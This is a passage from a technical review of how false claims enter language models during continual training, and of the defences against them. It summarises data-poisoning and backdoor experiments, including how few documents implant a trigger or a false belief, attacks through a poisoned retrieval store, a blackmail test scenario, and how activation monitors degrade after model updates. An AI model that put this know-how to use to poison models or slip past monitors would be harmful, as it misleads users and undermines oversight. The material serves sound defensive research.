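H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, and its inverse accounts for how the rest of the text would pull the weights back. For a model with eight billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

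Both formulas require a question whose answer is known to have changed, so they cannot detect unknown corruption. They also treat documents one at a time. If 500 documents contain the same false claim, removing any one changes almost nothing, although removing all of them might restore the fact. The reliable way to confirm a result is to repeat the update without the suspected documents, which is more practical in continual training than in pre-training because the run is shorter.

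### How many false documents a filter can afford to miss

A small number of training documents can cause one kind of damage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added documents in which random word pieces followed a trigger phrase. They wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

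The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13B model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Souly and colleagues then continued training an existing 6.9B model with documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on.

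If this holds for false facts as well, the percentage of bad documents a filter removes is a poor measure of safety. A filter that catches 90 per cent of 2,500 planted documents leaves 250, which was enough for the gibberish attack. Adding clean text wouldn't help much either. In the language-switching experiment, the backdoor weakened only slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text.

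But planting a trigger phrase is easier than changing a fact. Ordinary text doesn't train the model to continue an invented phrase in any particular way, so nothing counteracts the 250 documents. If the documents instead gave a false capital of France, every true statement of the capital in the training text would counteract them. The balance between true and false statements mattered a great deal in experiments by Churina and colleagues. Obscure facts probably fall between these two cases in difficulty.

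Slocum and colleagues tested how many documents it takes to implant a false claim by training models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000. Models usually began to favour the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and using more documents helped to implant claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Claims were easier to implant when the model was already more likely to give the false answer before training, and this probability accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of their measures. Filtering therefore matters most for plausible falsehoods, which are also the hardest for a filter to recognise.

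Their results also show the limits of removing duplicates. For plausible claims, a smaller set of documents implanted them just as well when the model read each document several times. For one highly implausible claim, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones reduced agreement in open-ended answers from 80 to 50 per cent. Removing duplicates would stop the repetition but leave the 40,000 different documents in place. The varied documents that a duplicate filter is most likely to miss also have the widest effect on the model. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, a wider range of document types barely changed the answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased how often the model applied the claim in related tasks.

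### Whether the apparent source matters

Labelling text by source works only if the model gives less weight to claims from doubtful sources. Earlier research by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which Slocum and colleagues cite, suggested that models can learn to do so. Slocum and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite their finished documents in several ways. One version attributed the false claims to famous people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third removed every sign of who was speaking. Models trained on each version accepted the claims about equally often.

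A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words, and it did weaken acceptance on some tests. The drop was clearest when the model had to choose between a full true description and a full false one, both in technical language. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the drop may not have happened because they sounded less authoritative.

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story, supported it only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with the story, or having them restate it more directly, substantially increased the model's acceptance of it. Making them look more realistic helped much less.

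These results are a serious problem for labelling and for any hope that a model will discount dubious pages unaided. They are a smaller problem for source weighting, because the developer applies the weight during training, so the model doesn't have to recognise that a source is unreliable. A forum post with a weight of 0.1 has less effect whether or not it looks credible. However, weighting doesn't address agreement between documents, and anyone who can generate 2,000 consistent articles for five dollars can generate 20,000 to make up for the lower weight.

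### Text that is labelled as false

A label could state that the document is false as well as naming its source. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In a second version, the notice also identified which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in the most implausible claims and had little or no effect on the others. The models readily classified the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy, but they still learned the claims. Even a notice that called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" didn't protect against the more plausible claims.

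One variation did work. The researchers trained a model on sample conversations that began with an instruction describing the false claims, labelling them as false and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The method failed when they put a similar instruction in front of documents, the format that continual pre-training uses.

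This experiment does not justify removing articles that debunk false claims as well. Its documents opened with a warning but then supported the claim for several hundred words, whereas a fact-checking article argues against the claim and usually gives the correct answer. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, corrected posts led to far fewer false claims than the originals did. This suggests that a correction needs to run through the whole text instead of appearing only at the top.

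### Beliefs that the text hardly ever states

Training text that contains almost no claims to check can still shift a model's answers towards a particular belief. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of a person who held one of six beliefs about themselves, such as being capable or being incapable. They trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on about 340 reactions per belief. They then gave the models a questionnaire about other matters, such as how they would explain an event or cope with it. Each question offered six answers, one for each belief. The share of answers that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7 per cent, the level expected by chance, to between 31 and 41 per cent.

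An automated check had rejected reactions that named the belief, and words naming it appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of those that remained. Some sentences without those words still came close to stating the belief, so Wu and colleagues rated every sentence by how easily a reader could infer the belief from it and trained models only on the half where this was hardest. The effect was smaller, but the belief spread to other kinds of question in the same proportion. Presenting the reactions as another person's thoughts or as examples on a therapy worksheet also weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

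The training also affected the models' factual answers. On questions that both models could answer, models trained on reactions from the "incapable" belief chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on reactions from the "capable" belief. No filter that checks statements about the world would have flagged the text that caused this change.

These beliefs are about the speaker, however, and a model probably has no firm view on whether "I" am capable. The study doesn't show that a model would stop believing Paris is the capital of France after training on text that assumes, without saying so, that the capital is Marseille. Slocum and colleagues found that restating a false claim directly makes it easier to implant, which suggests that hints are less effective for facts about the world. Even so, text with correct numbers can create a false impression, as the bushfire passages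 did by describing charges as arrests.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether screening could catch harmful training data. They compared text that instructed the model to assert a false fact with text that described a world in which the fact was true. The instructions caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, but after training on the descriptions, most models still favored the false answer. Screens for harmful content missed both kinds of text because neither looked harmful. Another detector did respond to the false facts, so the failure of one type of screen doesn't mean that all types fail.

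### How a supporter of filtering can reply

Supporters of filtering can accept most of these results and still argue for removing text before training. If labels fail to stop a model from learning a claim, developers have a reason to delete the document. Wu and colleagues recommend auditing first-person training data for unstated beliefs as well as for content. Developers would have to examine many texts together, since a single gloomy remark about a bus is weak evidence of a belief, but they have the whole collection available.

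A filter can also tolerate far more false alarms than a detector whose findings people must investigate. Suppose 5,000 documents in a collection of ten million support one false claim. A filter that catches 90 per cent of them leaves 500, which is fewer than the 2,000 at which Slocum and colleagues' models usually began to accept a false claim. If the filter also wrongly removes about 100,000 sound documents, the collection loses only 1 per cent of its good text.

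The reply is weaker if the accurate documents that a filter wrongly removes are mostly about the same subject as the false ones. A filter that flags unusual claims about a rare medicine may also remove the few accurate articles about it, leaving the false share as high as before. None of these experiments filtered a mixed collection, continued training a model on what was left and then tested its facts, so they show how false text gets past particular defences, but not how much protection a good filter would give in an ordinary update.

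## The case for limiting what an update can change

No filter will remove every false claim from a large collection of training text, and some claims become false only after the developer collects them. Some researchers therefore accept that false claims will get through and try to make training protect the facts the model has already learned.

Another reason to limit what an update can change is that training on true sentences can disturb other facts, so better filtering of the training text may not prevent losses. Öncel and colleagues continued training six open models on web pages that a filter had selected for educational quality. Every model's average score on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of its starting value. But on true/false questions about events before the models' original cutoff, 8.5 to 13.1 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong.

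A protective method can guard facts that the new text never mentions or facts that it contradicts. Nearly all the evidence concerns unmentioned facts, which are easier to protect.

### Replaying old text

Replay mixes documents from the original training into the new ones, so the update keeps reinforcing what the model learned earlier. Updates from the web contain some replay by accident. Öncel and colleagues found that five of the six models they studied improved overall on questions about older events, which they attribute mainly to pages that earlier crawls had already collected.

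Deliberate replay has a cost. If the developer can afford a fixed amount of training, every old document takes the place of a new one. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, trained models on legal and German text with different fixed shares of replay, and found that more replay reduced forgetting but also reduced how much the models learned. They therefore let old and new documents compete for places, using two scores:

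score of a new document = current model's error − specialist model's error

score of an old document = current model's error − original model's error

The specialist is a copy of the model that the researchers trained on the new text alone until it stopped improving. The score of a new document therefore estimates how much the model still has to learn from it, and the score of an old document measures how much the model has forgotten. At each step, a program scores twice as many documents as it needs and trains the model on the higher-scoring half. All old documents start with a score of zero, so training begins with new text only. If the error on an old document later rises from 2.0 to 2.3, its score of 0.3 ranks it above a new document that scores 0.1.

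On legal text, a 12-billion-weight Nemotron model from NVIDIA learned as much with this method as with a fixed replay share of 10 per cent. Its error on general text rose by 0.071 rather than 0.125, and its average score on multiple-choice tests dropped by 4.9 points rather than 6.7. On German text, the method settled at a replay share of 24 per cent and concentrated on the subjects that the model was forgetting fastest. The advantage on multiple-choice tests was smaller for Qwen models. Their original training text isn't public, so Thede and colleagues had to replay Nemotron's instead. Most developers who update another company's model would need a similar substitute.

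These experiments measured general ability and did not include planted falsehoods. The two scores would probably have mixed effects on a false claim. If the model learned that Marseille is the capital of France, its error on old documents that name Paris would rise, which would bring those documents back into training. But the new documents that name Marseille would also score highly, because the current model assigns them low probability and the specialist has learned them. After an election, old articles about the former prime minister would likewise return to training and work against the correct update. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) adds that replay scales badly, because the amount of past data to rehearse grows as the model keeps learning.

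### Penalties on moving weights and on changing answers

A penalty can protect old knowledge without using old documents at every step. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It attaches each weight to its old value with a kind of spring, and makes the spring stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. The training algorithm then minimises

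L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new text, θᵢ is a weight, and θᵢ* is its value before the update. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's importance. The developer estimates it by averaging, over old data, the squared gradient of the log probability with respect to that weight. A large Fᵢ means small changes to the weight noticeably alter the model's predictions on the old data.

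An invented model has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, which both start at 1. Its error on the new text is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)², which is zero when the weights add up to 4. The first weight has an importance (F₁) of 1, the second has an importance (F₂) of 0.125, and λ is 1. The last column below estimates the damage to old knowledge as ½(F₁ × change₁² + F₂ × change₂²).

| Training method | θ₁ | θ₂ | Error on new text | Estimated damage |
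|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.563 |
| Same penalty on both weights | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.20 | 2.60 | 0.020 | 0.180 |

Elastic weight consolidation does better than the equal penalty in both columns because it puts nearly all of the change in the weight that matters less to the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. Without a penalty, the networks lost the first task while learning the next. An equal penalty preserved more of the first task but restricted the networks too much for them to learn the next one properly. With elastic weight consolidation, they could learn the next task and still retain the first.

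The result depends on the network having a less important weight that can store the new information, and on good estimates of importance. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) applies the method to Gemma2, one of Google's open language models, and estimates importance from the model's performance on MMLU data, which protects academic subjects. A fact that the MMLU questions don't cover is protected only if it shares weights with facts they do cover. Even a covered fact is one of thousands in the average, so the weights that matter for it alone may still look unimportant.

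A developer can instead penalise changes in what the model answers and leave the weights free to move. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the old and new probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + β × average over prompts of Σ_y P_old(y | prompt) log [P_old(y | prompt) / P_new(y | prompt)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, the update lowered the probability of Paris from 0.60 to 0.20 and raised that of Marseille from 0.05 to 0.40. If we group all other answers together, the divergence is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.05 × ln 0.125 + 0.35 × ln 0.875, or about 0.51. The penalty acts directly on the false answer if the set includes a prompt about the capital of France, and otherwise protects the correct answer only indirectly.

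### Updating a few weights or separate memory slots

The simplest limit is a lower learning rate. Öncel and colleagues found that their models learned little at the lowest rates, while at the highest rates they lost right answers almost as fast as they gained them, or faster. LoRA limits how many parameters an update trains, but at a high enough rank a model can learn nearly as much with it as with full training. With ranks of 128 and 256, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.525 and 0.534 on questions about events after its cutoff, compared with 0.540 after full training and 0.484 before the update.

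Lin and colleagues make the limit much narrower. They replaced part of one layer in a model of 1.3 billion weights with a table of a million memory slots. For each word piece, the layer performs four lookups, and each lookup retrieves the 32 slots that best match the current activation and combines their contents. During an update, the researchers freeze the rest of the model and train only a few hundred slots at a time. They choose the slots with a formula that search engines use to find words typical of a document:

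score of slot i = (share of the batch's reads that go to slot i) × log [(B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1)]

B is the number of batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and bᵢ is how many of them use the slot. A slot that receives 5 per cent of the reads but appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches scores zero. Such a slot is probably used for something general, such as grammar. A slot that receives 1 per cent of the reads and appears in only nine ordinary batches scores 0.01 × ln 100.1, or about 0.046, so the update can change it.

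Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, one at a time, each in many paraphrases. They then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. The score fell by 89 per cent after full finetuning and by 71 per cent after LoRA training, but by only 11 per cent after sparse memory finetuning, which taught the new facts equally well. They used a different training algorithm for the sparse method, but state that the sparse method also caused less forgetting when all methods used the same algorithm.

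The model had its memory layer from the start of pre-training, unlike existing models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models after pre-training. It reports that the models learned quickly and forgot little, whereas full finetuning taught the model less and severely damaged its performance on school mathematics problems.

Choosing slots this way makes the method well suited to rewriting one fact without disturbing others, whether the new version is true or false. Lin and colleagues found that a question and all the paraphrases of its answer typically share 100 to 500 slots, and that the formula tends to select slots from this group. If a false sentence about the capital of France uses the slots that hold "Paris", ordinary text will rarely use those slots, so the formula will select them for updating.

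### How one new text leaks into unrelated answers

Training can also spread a newly learned word to answers where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues measured this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), using Outlandish, a set of 1,320 short texts ranging from plain facts to scrambled words. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, all names of colours, places, jobs or foods. In one text, people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning this text, a model also gave vermilion as a possible colour of polluted water, sand and human skin.

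The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each text, placing it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. They then measured what they call priming:

priming = average over test prompts of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

The test prompts, such as "The color of the sand typically is", share only the keyword's theme. If the probability of "vermilion" after this prompt rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the ratio is 50. A large ratio doesn't always mean that the model's answer changed, because the starting probability can be tiny, but Sun and colleagues confirmed that the models also produced the keyword more often.

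The leak was predictable before training from the probability the model gave the keyword in its original sentence. The leak was strong when that probability was below about one in 1,000 and weak above that. The pattern held in Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma models and in Llama. Training on a text three times was enough to produce it, even with 20 training steps between repetitions. A false claim that contradicts what a model has learned is almost by definition improbable to that model, so it should be among the claims that leak most. True but surprising news should leak as well.

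Sun and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the leak. In the first, which they call stepping stones, a language model rewrites the text with intermediate explanations that make the keyword less surprising. On the 48 texts that leaked most, this cut priming by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama.

Sun and colleagues' other method discards the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes in an update and keeps the others. Researchers who thin out an update usually keep the largest changes and discard the rest. The method cut median priming in PaLM 2 by 96 per cent, and the model predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. Sun and colleagues can't yet explain why it works.

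With both methods, the models still learned the original text. They would still link joy with vermilion but would no longer call sand vermilion. If a document were false, the stepping-stone method would even require the developer to generate more text supporting the false claim.

### Grafting an update onto the post-trained model

Developers have a particular reason to worry about side effects when they update a post-trained model. They can update the base model and repeat post-training afterwards, which is expensive, or train the post-trained model directly on plain text, which is cheap but can undo part of its earlier training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a cheap method that does less damage, which they call grafting. They train a LoRA adapter on the base model and then add the resulting weight change, Δ, to the post-trained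 model:

θ_graft = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

A weight might be 2.0 in the base model and 2.3 after post-training. If an update moves the base weight to 2.1, grafting adds that change of 0.1 to the post-trained weight, giving 2.4. Adding the existing post-training change of 0.3 to the updated base weight gives exactly the same result. But actually post-training the updated base model might have moved the weights differently, so grafting only approximates that more expensive procedure.

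Nutter and colleagues tested it with synthetic document finetuning. Their documents described AI models with four unusual behaviours, such as promoting themselves, and mentioned invented companies and people. Ordinary finetuning of the post-trained model taught it that these inventions were real, as intended. It also made the model more likely to accept other made-up names that were not in the documents, a side effect they call reality drift. They measured this drift by asking the model whether various things are real, then subtracting the average probability of "real" for made-up things from the average for real things such as penicillin. A large gap means the model distinguishes the two well. They also measured how consistently a model prefers one item to another across many pairs.

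| Model and measure | Untouched | Ordinary finetuning | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, real minus made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, real minus known fiction | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, consistency of preferences | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, real minus made-up | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, real minus known fiction | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, consistency of preferences | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |

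After ordinary finetuning, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. The grafted model gave him 25 per cent, so grafting reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Linear probes fitted to the original model also separated truth from fiction better on grafted models.

Grafting did nothing to prevent the false belief. Belief in the claims the documents invented reached 98.1 per cent in the grafted Qwen model, compared with 95.1 per cent after ordinary finetuning. In Llama, the figures were 97.8 and 94.8 per cent. A developer who grafted an update naming Marseille as the capital of France should therefore expect the model to answer Marseille.

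A test with five false facts on Qwen3-14B supports limiting what an update can change. Belief in the false facts rose from 9.8 per cent to 81.8 per cent after grafting and to 92.8 per cent after ordinary finetuning. The gap between real and made-up things was 87.3 points before training, 80.5 after grafting and 67.4 after ordinary finetuning. The weaker belief after grafting doesn't explain its larger gap. When Nutter and colleagues stopped ordinary finetuning early, with belief at 84.2 per cent, the gap was only 60.3 points.

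Average capability fell from 78.9 to 63.6 with ordinary finetuning but only to 78.1 with grafting. The smaller drop could be a disadvantage for a developer who doesn't know that the new text contains falsehoods, because a drop of 15 points might prompt an investigation, while a drop of less than one point probably wouldn't.

In the largest model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion weights), grafting avoided 61 per cent of the loss in consistent preferences that ordinary finetuning caused, and 37 per cent of the reality drift. This test covered one behaviour and one training run. In the Llama model, grafting also weakened the intended behaviour, from 74.6 to 42.5 on a scale of 100, so part of the reduced damage there may come from a weaker update.

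To check the approximation, the researchers also ran the compute-intensive procedure, full updating followed by post-training, on Qwen3-14B. They used 200,000 post-training examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. This procedure caused almost no reality drift, while grafting avoided only 34 per cent of the drift caused by ordinary finetuning. The fully updated and post-trained model solved 92 per cent of school mathematics problems, compared with 65 per cent for the grafted model and 3 per cent for the model with ordinary finetuning.

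The benefit depends on training the adapter before post-training begins. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters at several stages of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, and moved the adapters between versions. Only the adapter from before post-training largely preserved the model's preferences and its separation of real from made-up things, and it did so in every later version they tried.

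A grafted update also avoids any weakening that later post-training would cause. When a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model was trained on documents about good conduct before the first stage of post-training, its rate of blackmail in a test scenario after that stage was 31.5 per cent, down from 37 per cent without the documents. Grafting the same update after that stage reduced the rate to 1.2 per cent. If false facts behave the same way, grafting could install them more firmly than full retraining would.

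### Keeping new facts outside the weights

The strictest limit is to leave the weights alone and keep new facts in a searchable store of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds the documents closest to a user's question and places them in the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. The developer updates a fact by replacing a document and reverses the update by restoring the old one.

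This also seems to reduce leaks. When Sun and colleagues put the Outlandish texts in the prompt instead of training on them, surprising keywords spread to other answers far less predictably. *What happens when LLMs learn new things?*, an account by one of the researchers, reports much less priming overall, though the models reproduced the texts about equally well either way.

However, a model can give the false answer even when the original fact survives in its weights. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, turned every question of the MMLU test into a short reference article and had a language model write 12 damaged versions of each, producing a store of 182,546 documents. They asked five models 700 of the questions, each time searching only one kind of document and supplying the five closest matches. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The column for false documents averages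 the results for three versions in which a wrong answer replaced the right one. In the mixed store, about 79 per cent of the retrieved passages were damaged.

| Model | No documents | Clean documents | False documents | Mixed store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 81.6 |
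| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 74.7 |

Every model did worse with false documents than with none. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents, but false documents overturned far more of its correct answers, so a model's knowledge is a poor guide to how well it resists a false document. Across the models, documents that asserted a wrong answer overturned 25 to 72 per cent of the answers that had been right with clean documents. Wrong digits and irrelevant filler overturned fewer than 10 per cent.

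The models did much better with the mixed store, probably because a correct version was often among the five documents. Half the types of damage in that store were also fairly harmless, so the 79 per cent figure overstates how much of the text was misleading.

The test is harsh in some respects. The clean articles contain the answer to the test question, which explains the scores near 100, and the prompt did not tell the models to question the documents. One language model wrote all the damaged versions, and Yang and colleagues present the results as a way to compare systems, not as a forecast of failure rates. Still, an external store needs the same filtering as a training collection. With a store, however, the developer can see which documents the model received and remove a bad one without retraining. Lin and colleagues doubt that a store can replace training for skills such as programming,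 where it is less clear what to look up.

### Whether a brake on false facts also holds back true ones

The main objection to limiting updates is that a penalty on changed answers, like the log-likelihood difference, can't distinguish corruption from a legitimate change. Limiting an update could therefore preserve errors and outdated facts as effectively as correct facts.

Results from Öncel and colleagues support the objection. They compared 191 combinations of model, learning rate, training text and adapter size, and plotted the share of answers that went from right to wrong against the share that went from wrong to right. The best-fitting line was

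share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 0.025

On this line, a model that gained 20 per cent would lose about 14.5 per cent, and each additional right answer would mean losing about 0.6 of an old one. No combination achieved large gains with almost no losses. The researchers attribute this to facts sharing weights.

Part of this relationship may have nothing to do with knowledge. Many of the questions were true/false, and a model that barely favors one answer can switch in either direction after a small random change to its weights. Larger changes would then produce both more gains and more losses. Most models changed fewer answers on the multiple-choice questions, which fits this explanation.

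One reply is that a developer can reduce side effects without slowing the intended learning. With sparse memory finetuning, a model learned as many new facts as with full finetuning and lost far fewer old ones. Replay on demand also reduced forgetting without reducing learning. But this answers only half of the objection, because these methods leave the intended change alone, and if the update contains false text, that change includes the falsehood.

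Another possibility is to protect only facts that should not change. A developer could estimate importance, or penalise changed answers, using questions about atomic numbers and past events but not about current officeholders. The limit would then rarely stop the model from learning real news. It would still block corrections to long-standing errors on the protected list, and it would do little to protect facts missing from the list. None of these studies tested such a list on text containing both false claims and real changes.

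Limiting all changes equally might also favour true changes over false ones, if the true ones appear in more documents. A stronger limit means that the model needs more repetition before it changes an answer. Thousands of pages will usually report an election result, while an ordinary mistake may appear on only a few. The argument fails when false articles are mass-produced, and a uniform limit also makes it harder for the model to learn facts that few people write about.

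Developers can avoid much of the trade-off by making updates provisional. They can keep each update in a separate adapter, as Öncel and colleagues point out, and withdraw it if it goes wrong. *What happens when LLMs learn new things?* suggests a short-term store that would hold surprising information until the model has more context, much as the hippocampus is thought to do. This would delay the learning of true facts instead of permanently limiting it. Withdrawing an adapter removes every correct fact it added along with the false one, and some facts that an update seems to have erased turn out to be recoverable without withdrawing the adapter. In either case, the developer first has to discover that an answer has gone wrong.

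## The case for reading facts from the model's activations

When a developer asks a model a question, the answer may depend on the wording. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked the base version of OLMo 2 whether short chat messages came from a human or an AI. The model favoured "AI" for 89 per cent of the messages when the two options were in one order, and for none of them when the order was reversed.

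Some researchers therefore propose examining the activations that precede the answer instead of the answer itself. Measurements of these activations might depend less on how a question is worded. They would also give a number for each fact at every checkpoint, so a developer might see a fact weakening before any answer changed. But the log-likelihood difference can also show gradual change, so measuring activations is worth the extra effort only if it provides information that the answer probabilities don't.

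Laubrock found that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reveal. He asked six base models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and their post-trained versions to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Converted to AUC, the answers of the OLMo 2 base model scored 0.71. Those of the base version of Apertus, another open model, scored 0.27, so it tended to rate false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Yet a linear probe on either base model's activations separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. After the first stage of post-training, both models' answers scored 0.99 or higher. A developer who relied on the base models' answers would have wrongly concluded that they lacked the information.

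### Building a truth probe

A researcher starts with statements that are known to be true or false. Laubrock used a public collection by Marks and Tegmark, which contains 748 pairs of statements about cities that differ in a single fact. The researcher runs each statement through the model and records the activation at its last word piece, at a chosen layer. By that position the model has processed the whole statement, so the activation can reflect how its parts fit together. Logistic regression then turns the activation into a probability:

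p(true) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number called the offset, and σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. It usually adds a penalty on large weights, because an activation has thousands of entries and a probe could otherwise fit a few hundred statements by accident. The language model's own weights stay as they are.

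Suppose an activation has only two entries, and fitting gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A statement with the activation (1.0, 0.5) scores 1.0, which σ converts to a probability of 0.73. If the same statement has the activation (0.4, 0.9) after an update, it scores −0.6 and the probability falls to 0.35.

A simpler version, the mass-mean probe, sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones, so w needs no fitting.

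The researcher then tests the probe on statements not used to fit it. Related statements should all go in either the fitting set or the test set, or the probe may score well only because it was fitted on other statements about the same city. As a check, shuffling the labels before fitting should bring the AUC down to about 0.5, as it did for Laubrock's probes of authorship. Replacing the model's weights with random ones should do the same if the probe depends on something the model learned in training.

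### Running the probe during an update

Before the update, the developer fits the probe on the original model and draws up a list of facts to watch. Each fact needs several true statements and matching false ones, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Marseille", and the probe must not have trained on any of them. At every checkpoint, the developer runs all the statements through the model again and calculates a margin for each fact:

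margin = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues use this margin to measure how far a true fact still scores above an implanted falsehood after finetuning. They divide by s, the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts, so that margins for different facts can be compared. If s is 0.8 and the statements about Paris and Marseille score 1.4 and −1.0, the margin is 3.0. If they score 0.6 and −0.2 at a later checkpoint, the margin has fallen to 1.0, and the developer can examine the text the model was trained on between the two checkpoints.

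If each score is w · x + b, taking the difference between two scores cancels the offset b. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that moving statements from plain text into a chat format changed the offset of its truth probe but not the direction. A margin would therefore still work after that change of format, while a fixed threshold on the scores might not.

The monitor takes little computation. With 10,000 facts, two statements per fact and ten word pieces per statement, the model processes 200,000 word pieces at each checkpoint. The main constraint is the list of facts, because the monitor does not check facts that are missing from it.

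### How often an update breaks a monitor

This procedure works only if a probe fitted to the original model still works on the updated one. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this on two post-trained models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan fitted probes for four properties of a prompt: whether it was harmful, concerned a high-stakes situation, or contained personal information, and whether the model should refuse it. Duan then froze the probes, changed the models in up to twelve ways, and measured the AUC again.

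Some of the changes were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Others were LoRA adapters, either kept separate or merged into the weights. QLoRA combines the two by training an adapter on a quantized model. The experiment produced 2,520 cases across six layers and five versions of each probe.

| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
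|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and it evidently preserves most of the activations too. Continual pre-training is more like LoRA, since neither form of training is meant to keep outputs the same. It often changes all the weights, so results from LoRA may even understate the problem.

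The percentages are less reliable than they would be with 2,520 independent cases, because most of the cases repeat the same few updates with a different layer, property or version of the probe. The LoRA results come from three adapters per model and the QLoRA results from one. The percentages also vary greatly by property, with large drops in 57 per cent of cases for personal information but only 8 per cent for refusal. Part of that gap may be due to the choice of updates, because some adapters were trained to rewrite text containing personal information.

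Most of the damaged monitors were easy to repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of a model, and used the pairs of activations to fit a matrix A that maps the new activations onto the old ones. The frozen probe then scores Ax instead of x. Of the 216 cases he tested, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired them all. He used a lenient threshold, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC, but probes typically recovered much more. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 before the update. Random matrices and mismatched pairs of activations made the scores worse, so the repair depended on fitting A to matched pairs. Probes refitted with labels on the updated models also recovered a median of 98 per cent of the loss. Duan concludes that the information usually survives an update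 but moves away from the direction that the frozen probe measures.

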